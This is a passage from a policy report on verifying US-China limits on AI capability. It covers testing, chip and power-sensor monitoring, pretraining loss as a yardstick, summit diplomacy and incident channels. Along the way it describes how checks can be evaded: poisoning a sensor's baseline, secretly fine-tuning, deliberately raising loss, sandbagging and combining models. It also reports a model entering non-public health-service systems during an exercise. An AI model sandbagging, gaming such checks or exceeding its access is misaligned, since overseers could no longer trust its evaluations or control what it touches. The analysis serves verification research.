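| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
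| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal the project | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a secret model and the layers were independent, at least one of the six would expose it about 88% of the time. That might well be enough to deter cheating. But the layers are probably not independent, since a security service that could silence whistleblowers could also coach interviewees. The three layers that rely on people are available now, but a country could probably evade the three that rely on devices until engineers had made substantial progress.

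The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Training a leading model from scratch takes that much computing, but improving one does not. A developer could take a declared model that had passed the test and secretly fine-tune it at a small fraction of the original cost. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training follows agreed rules. The second is arguably harder but would let some training continue. A treaty that permits training up to a capability limit needs both kinds of check.

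In the laboratory, sensors can already detect when an AI chip is training a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a chip while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detection program learned to recognize the permitted activities, idling and running a model, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, even when the operator used one of five disguises. In a continuous trial, it caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between permitted work, typically within three seconds.

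The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each of 10,000 chips in a data centre, the inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need to combine signals from many chips or accept slower detection. The working draft notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If a cheat can always blame a malfunction, detection deters much less, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The draft proposes that both states agree in advance on steps for investigating alarms.

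Kimpson also found a way to defeat the sensor. The program needs an initial recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program may learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. The first recording would therefore need close supervision. Even then, this kind of power sensor would probably not detect an undeclared model that only answered questions, because the current would look much like that of permitted use.

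A state might also build a data centre that no inspector knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100-equivalent chips as the size of facility that outsiders can detect, but notes that this figure comes from a single analysis and is not a lower bound. It also says that researchers have not studied active concealment closely enough. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them than search for hidden buildings. Tracking is harder for chips that left the factory before the treaty.

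A developer could evade the test without a secret model by combining several models that each score below 50% and pass, but exceed the limit when they work together. Harack and colleagues list such "aggregate models", along with sandbagging, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A treaty could reduce this risk by testing the combinations that developers actually use, but there are far too many possible combinations to test them all.

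### Practising before a treaty

Companies are already reluctant to reveal evidence about their models, even when no rival state is involved. The AViD summary says that outside evaluators often have few resources and limited visibility into how companies develop models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. But Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

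METR saw the evidence that Anthropic withheld, but a Chinese official reading the published assessment would not. Anthropic's reason for withholding it would apply even more strongly to a Chinese testing team, which would work for a rival government. A shared test would require less disclosure in one respect, because only a score would be published, not the reasoning behind it. But the visiting testers would still need the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

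Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, propose an expert exchange on verification. They recommend preparing the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also discusses verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation between rivals. The underlying methods have some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favours repeatable third-party tests and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights.

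The United States and China held expert exchanges in the 1990s, when American weapons scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026). The Americans taught their hosts how to keep track of nuclear material and verify arms control. They also learned the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A Chinese security official could reasonably cite the exchange as an argument against letting American engineers near an AI laboratory.

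*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the current talks to an exchange of technical best practices, with no negotiation and no arms-control-style deal. A rehearsal of the shared test could probably fit within those limits if it used models with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and one of DeepSeek's models.

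## Pretraining loss and compute as common yardsticks

Because no test can show that a model complies with a possibility standard, some proposals limit a quantity that developers can measure without knowing everything the model can do. The main candidates are the amount of computing used in training and the pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. Either measure would help the United States and China only if both could check it and it meant roughly the same thing in both countries.

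### Counting operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The institute prefers a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

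Governments might be able to check these limits because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and only a few factories make them. Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones and monitor whether they were training new models or running old ones. Operations can also be counted the same way in both countries, while a test score depends on who runs the test.

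The draft relies on tracking chips because training runs can reach its compute thresholds in facilities that may be too small for outsiders to detect. If one Nvidia H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* used ten times as many chips, 10,000, as the size of a facility outsiders can detect. The monitoring threshold is even harder to police because ten chips could reach it in the same time.

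Compute limits also miss improvements in training methods, which let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. California and New York use 10²⁶ as the threshold in their frontier AI laws. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵.

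The draft treaty tries to deal with this by also banning research into better algorithms. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban, because such research doesn't require a warehouse of chips. Fine-tuning is another gap. It takes so little compute that a developer could usually fine-tune a model trained at the ban line without crossing the monitoring line, if the fine-tuning counted as a separate run.

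### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. To measure it, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

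and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a cap on ability would set a minimum loss.

OpenAI released its models' losses along with the essay. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

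That uncertainty is the best argument for the proposal, because a falling loss might warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, while a test of hacking ability can detect only hacking. Pachocki therefore wants developers to adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the essay gives no figure or date for the first limit.

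The proposal is addressed to rival companies, but loss also has some advantages for a treaty between states. Inspectors would only have to run a text through the model once in a sealed room and read off one number. They would not need a scaffold, repeated attempts or a team of engineers spending three weeks on elicitation.

Negotiators would have little time to agree on a number, though. Cotra and Denain fitted a line to OpenAI's data and found that loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in another two and a half months.

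### Putting losses on one scale

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and released Anthropic's losses too. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability, has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the gap doesn't mean that Claude is three times better at predicting text. Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

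Losses are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities total 900 for each. If one model's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300 shorter tokens, its loss is 0.69, and it appears to have entered the range that worries Pachocki. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word.

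Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment is not hard. Comparisons between one company's own models may also need it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in the company's tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

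The two governments would also have to agree on the text used to measure loss. A model trained mostly on English would probably do worse on Chinese, and one trained heavily on code would do better on code. A mixture of different texts might work, since small changes to the mixture may not matter much. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measured open-weight models on three mixtures of web text, code and other material, and the results correlated strongly across the mixtures. The text would have to stay secret until the measurement, because a developer who had it could train on it or deliberately avoid it.

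Access would be unequal here too. Anyone can measure the loss of an open-weight model if its developer has also published the base model, the version before post-training. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it didn't fit on the available machine. Chinese researchers can't measure the loss of the leading American models themselves, so the United States would have to grant them access or ask them to trust its figures.

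### Raising the loss on purpose

If a rule set a minimum loss, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

A less obvious fault would be enough to make a model look weaker than it is. If a developer made a model assign very low probabilities to the correct token in 1% of cases, adding 10 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then measure 0.78, worse than the 0.761 that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra.

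Companies could also raise the loss without planting a fault. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists changes to the last stage of pretraining, training goals other than predicting the next token, and test text in a format the model is not used to. None of these has to harm the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it, whereas lowering a score on useful tasks means either selling a worse product or lying about how well the product performs.

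Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. A state that believed its rival was cheating would probably do it, even if companies that want the scheme to work might not.

Inspectors could train the model briefly on similar text before measuring it, which would probably undo a crude fault. But they would then need rules on how much training to allow, which would remove much of the advantage that loss has over an ordinary capability test. They would also have to confirm that the base model they measured was the one the deployed model was built from. Comparing hashes can't establish this, because post-training changes the weights.

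### Abilities that loss does not register

Kaplan's main objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
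|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses are almost equal because, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o, so their gains came from post-training. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

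Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it. But Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the original index, scores o1 at about 142.7 and o3 at about 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures. It also estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in loss.

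According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak. Ordinary tests have the same limitation.

The relation between loss and ability also seems to change over time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Epoch's and METR's capability indices show no acceleration to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. If they are right, a limit of 0.70 could correspond to quite different abilities in different years.

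Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan admits, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

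Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether that model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures. With a capability score, however, the two governments would again have to argue about scaffolds and testing budgets, which using a single number was supposed to avoid.

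### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula to their scores on Epoch's index:

score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The loss figures were adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, the formula predicts an improvement of 6.9 points a year (the value of c). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the reasoning era, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the result applied to all leading models, a cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most.

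The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, but 19 models over 18 months is a small sample. Results changed more when Ivanov looked at models from only one laboratory, although 52% stayed within the margins of error. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. A cap would change the trend, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and best researchers to post-training. The true slowdown could therefore be smaller than half. The estimate also assumes that nobody games the loss.

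Two countries that kept to the same cap could still have models of different capability. Suppose both reach the minimum loss the cap allows on the same day, and post-training then adds 9 points a year in one country and 5 in the other. After two years the first country is 8 points ahead, or about seven months of progress at the open-weight trend, though both have complied fully. A compute cap would similarly favour whichever country got more capability from each operation.

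## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and said

None of the public texts from the American and Chinese leaders' 2026 summits sets a limit on loss, computing or test scores. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. The Americans say both also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments fall well short of a capability limit, but they are the best evidence of what each government might sign.

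### Two texts of the September agreement

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the September 2026 summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

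Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting SI incidents, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency, also calls the technology AI throughout. CBS News'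 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that there were no major breakthroughs.

A treaty that limited "super intelligence" (SI) without defining it could cover every chatbot or perhaps no existing system. Trump introduced the term because he disliked "AI", and Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than people. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) takes Trump's term in that sense, but ChinaTechNews.com treats it as another name for AI in general.

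### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange due that month. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session where experts compared test methods.

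Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

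The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" can be interpreted in many ways, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
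|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not listed in the public summary of the September agreement |
| Guardrails | Trump said the leaders favoured a minimum | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

Each government chooses what to publicise, so the gaps do not prove that the two sides disagreed. But in a dispute over military AI, China could point out that its own account of the meeting contains no such promise.

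A rule about human involvement also regulates how armed forces use a model rather than what the model can do. Vaynman and Volpe recommended this kind of rule for AI. The two governments wouldn't have to argue about elicitation, but an outsider still couldn't easily tell whether an officer considered a strike before approving it.

### What each government says about limits

Trump has fairly consistently opposed limits. On the day of the September talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen, on the same day as the talk of minimum guardrails, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful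 management.

The two Shenzhen remarks are compatible if Trump has a light arrangement between two countries in mind. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would fit that description. A ban on releasing models above an agreed score would be much harder to present as a minimum.

Xi sounds more open to rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him saying in Washington that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. However, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. A limit that stopped both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead, so Xi's general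 support for rules does not show which limits he would accept.

"Human control" is also a different goal from limited capability. A model that can hack into power stations may fully obey the intelligence service that runs it, so it would comply with a rule requiring human control even though it exceeded a limit on hacking capability.

None of these statements offers foreign testers access to a model. Bessent's exchange of practices would let each government describe how it tests, while each could continue testing its own models in private. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

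American policy leans towards keeping thresholds secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which determines whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. This arrangement is closest to an elicitable standard, because the testers' time is limited. The 30 days would be enough for the sample protocol described earlier if both teams worked during the same three weeks.

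But the United States classified the benchmark for fear that a published threshold would reveal too much about its cyber operations. China could hardly accept a limit it was not allowed to read. The two governments could share the threshold in secret, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the definition of a test "in an ABM mode", but outsiders would again be unable to judge accusations of violations.

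### Who would do the testing

Even if the leaders agreed on a test, it is unclear which officials would run it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the ones with the power to act on the results.

CAISI, whose tests of Chinese models were discussed earlier, has the most expertise in the United States. It has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the agency to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented the executive order, but in July it was publishing tests of Chinese models again.

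Other American bodies have parts of the job:

| Body | What it brings | Why it is an awkward choice |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | AI expertise, classified hacking skills and political weight | It is a core intelligence agency with an offensive mission |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination, and a large part in drafting the June order | Its remit is network defence, not model testing |
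| Department of Energy | Top Secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 | Its practice covers a narrow set of dangers |
| State Department | Experience of arms control | AI companies' commercial interests may not fit an arms-control framework |
| Treasury | Bessent's leadership of the talks and access to the president | It has a small staff and little history in AI |

The choice would affect what kind of standard was possible. Intelligence officers could probably elicit more hacking ability than anyone else in the government, but China would be reluctant to give them access to its models. CAISI is more suitable for a technical exchange, but it has published comparisons of the two countries' models, which makes it a politically awkward partner too. Export controls could also be an obstacle. Asia Society describes an American order that barred foreign nationals from using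 Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Under a similar rule, Chinese engineers would need an exemption to join a shared test.

China's responsibilities are just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration, several economic and technology ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the armed forces all have an interest in AI, as do technical networks such as the China AI Safety and Development Association. But Asia Society finds no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Shanghai AI Lab has shown it can test both countries' models, but its results do not commit any ministry to act.

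Asia Society expects at least one or two years of work before a layered arrangement emerges, in which experts discuss tests and senior officials oversee them. It suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to third parties. But the test questions could themselves reveal weapons secrets. Hacking ability is easier to score but more politically sensitive, because American officials already accuse China of attacking critical infrastructure.

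IFP, an American policy institute, proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and clearer roles for the other agencies. It also wants the United States to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. These steps would help, but a bigger budget would not give CAISI the authority to commit the American government to a result.

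### Red lines drawn up by scientists

Scientists from both countries have been more willing than their governments to say what AI should not be able to do. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, produced a statement in Beijing with five red lines. The signatories included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement did not specify any standard of evidence, but the wording of each line suggests one:

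| Red line in the Beijing statement, paraphrased | Closest standard |
|---|---|
| No system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Possibility |
| No system should act to increase its power unduly | Demonstrated, because the line concerns actions |
| No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Elicitable, if testers compare people working with and without the model |
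| No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own | Possibility |
| No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other lines | Possibility |

Three of the five lines prohibit an ability even if no one has observed it. The last is especially hard to test, since a model that had crossed it would be good at hiding that. The statement also made developers responsible for showing convincingly that their models would not cross the lines, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests alone can't show this under a possibility standard, and nobody yet knows how to prove it for a leading model.

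The scientists called for methods to turn the red lines into workable tests before models came close to crossing them. If governments let such tests decide whether a model had crossed a line, the three lines based on what a model could do would instead be based on what testers can get it to do.

A second statement, from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, went further and called for specific, verifiable red lines on the behaviour of AI systems, taking account of both what a system can do and how likely it is to do it. It also proposed an international body through which national safety authorities could standardise their evaluation methods. Observed behaviour fits a demonstrated standard, and common methods for measuring ability would fit an elicitable one. The Shanghai wording is therefore easier to turn into a treaty, but it would permit any ability that the agreed methods failed to detect.

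The scientists cannot bind their governments, and it is much easier to agree on the wording of a statement than on a score. But the statements show that prominent experts in both countries can accept the same list of dangers, which gives negotiators a starting point.

### Why both governments may refuse a limit

Rivalry gives both governments reasons to refuse a common test. Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he also spoke of writing American practices and values into the rules and then rolling them out to the world. That approach is unlikely to persuade China that a common test would be neutral.

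Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators and state media thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls whatever happened. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

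Those controls also give the United States less reason to seek a treaty, because it can restrict chips without Chinese consent, inspectors or a definition of capability. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will see little reason to hold back its own models in exchange for a promise from China.

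Accusations of theft add to the distrust. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models by training on their output. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the charge "groundless". Officials who believe the charge will not want Chinese testers to spend three weeks with an American model, even in a sealed room.

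The sceptics are probably right that neither government will accept a ban on models above a stated ability in the near future, since no public statement from either leader comes close to accepting one. A serious accident could change their positions, and the two governments have already moved from no dialogue to an incident channel within a few months. But the channel does not require either of them to give up a model.

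### Warnings after an incident

Notification could work with a demonstrated standard, because an incident is something that has already happened. An illustrative clause:

> Each side will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that a model developed on its territory has entered an outside computer network without permission.

The evidence for applying this clause is a record of the intrusion, so nobody has to decide what the model might have done with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides only have to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities for such a mechanism to work, and do not have to trust each other first.

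The real agreement still lacks a clause like this. EconoTimes reports that the public documents do not define an incident or specify who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The illustrative clause would require the United States to tell China about this, but a clause limited to threats to national security, which is how Bessent described the American proposal in September, probably would not.

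In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This danger also gives the country responsible for an accident a reason to report it quickly. If a Chinese model escaped and damaged an American network, Beijing would want to explain the accident before Washington retaliated. A demonstrated capability limit, however, gives a country a reason not to report quickly.

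A warning system can still fail if nobody answers. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up the AI channel but doubts whether they would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the plan leaves out private companies, which will often be the first to know about an incident.

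The governments could later extend the channel from accidents to test results, for example by reporting any recorded run that exceeded an agreed score. That would still be a demonstrated standard, so testing would have to be compulsory, but each side would learn about dangerous models before they escaped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The governments could share test methods for older public models, which would not require either of them to accept a limit.

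## Whether unequal testing skill favours one side

A government will refuse a common test that it expects to help its rival, however well the test works. China might worry that any shared standard would favour the stronger country, currently the United States. But a country can be stronger because it has the better model or because it is better at elicitation, and these two strengths have very different effects under a capability limit.

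### Better models and better testers

Suppose the best possible testing method would get a score of 80 on the Agreed Tasks from country A's model and 60 from country B's. The limit is 50, and both countries' testers get 80% of the best possible score from any model. A's model then scores 64, which is over the limit, and B's scores 48, which is under it, no matter which country does the testing. When only the models differ, the limit restricts the country with the better one.

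Skill at elicitation has a less predictable effect, because it raises the score of any model the testers work on, including a rival's. This skill is also harder to measure. The UK's AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A team could therefore be much better at eliciting capabilities from its own country's models than from foreign ones. Even an experienced institute may elicit less from a model than other testers do. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

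It isn't clear which country is better at elicitation. CAISI got better performance from one DeepSeek model than Shanghai AI Lab did, but different settings may explain the whole gap. American companies build the most capable models and so have had more practice with them, which probably gives the United States some advantage. The evidence about the models themselves is much better than the evidence about elicitation skill.

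### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its data end in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. UK AISI estimated from hacking tests that the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

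Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", and the top American model led by 2.7% in March. These figures may be consistent with the estimates in months. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145. The difference is less than 6%, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year it takes about seven and a half months to make up.

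Measuring the lead in months is more useful for a treaty, because it shows how long the leader would have to wait. Suppose the limit were slightly above what the best American model can do today. American companies would reach it first and have to stop. Chinese companies would reach it about seven months later, ending the American lead in permitted models. Beijing's objection to measures that would keep it from catching up therefore applies more to a freeze at present levels than to a common limit.

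A common limit therefore restricts the leader more, at least at first. Daley argues that a country has no incentive to join even a monitoring agreement if it expects its lead to become durable and decisive, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. A country that expects to fall behind may welcome the warning. Daley considers an agreement most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

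The size of the gap may also affect the terms. Finke, who assumes a seven-month American lead, thinks a larger one would allow conditions that track the danger more closely but are harder to verify. This view assumes the leading country cares most about reducing the danger. If it cares more about staying ahead, a larger lead would probably make it less willing to sign any agreement.

### Equal models and unequal testers

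Now suppose that A and B hold equally capable models, but A has better testers. Each model could reach 70 under the best method, which nobody has found yet, and the limit is still 50. A's testers can get a score of 60 from either model, and B's testers can get 40.

| Testing rule | A's model | B's model | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
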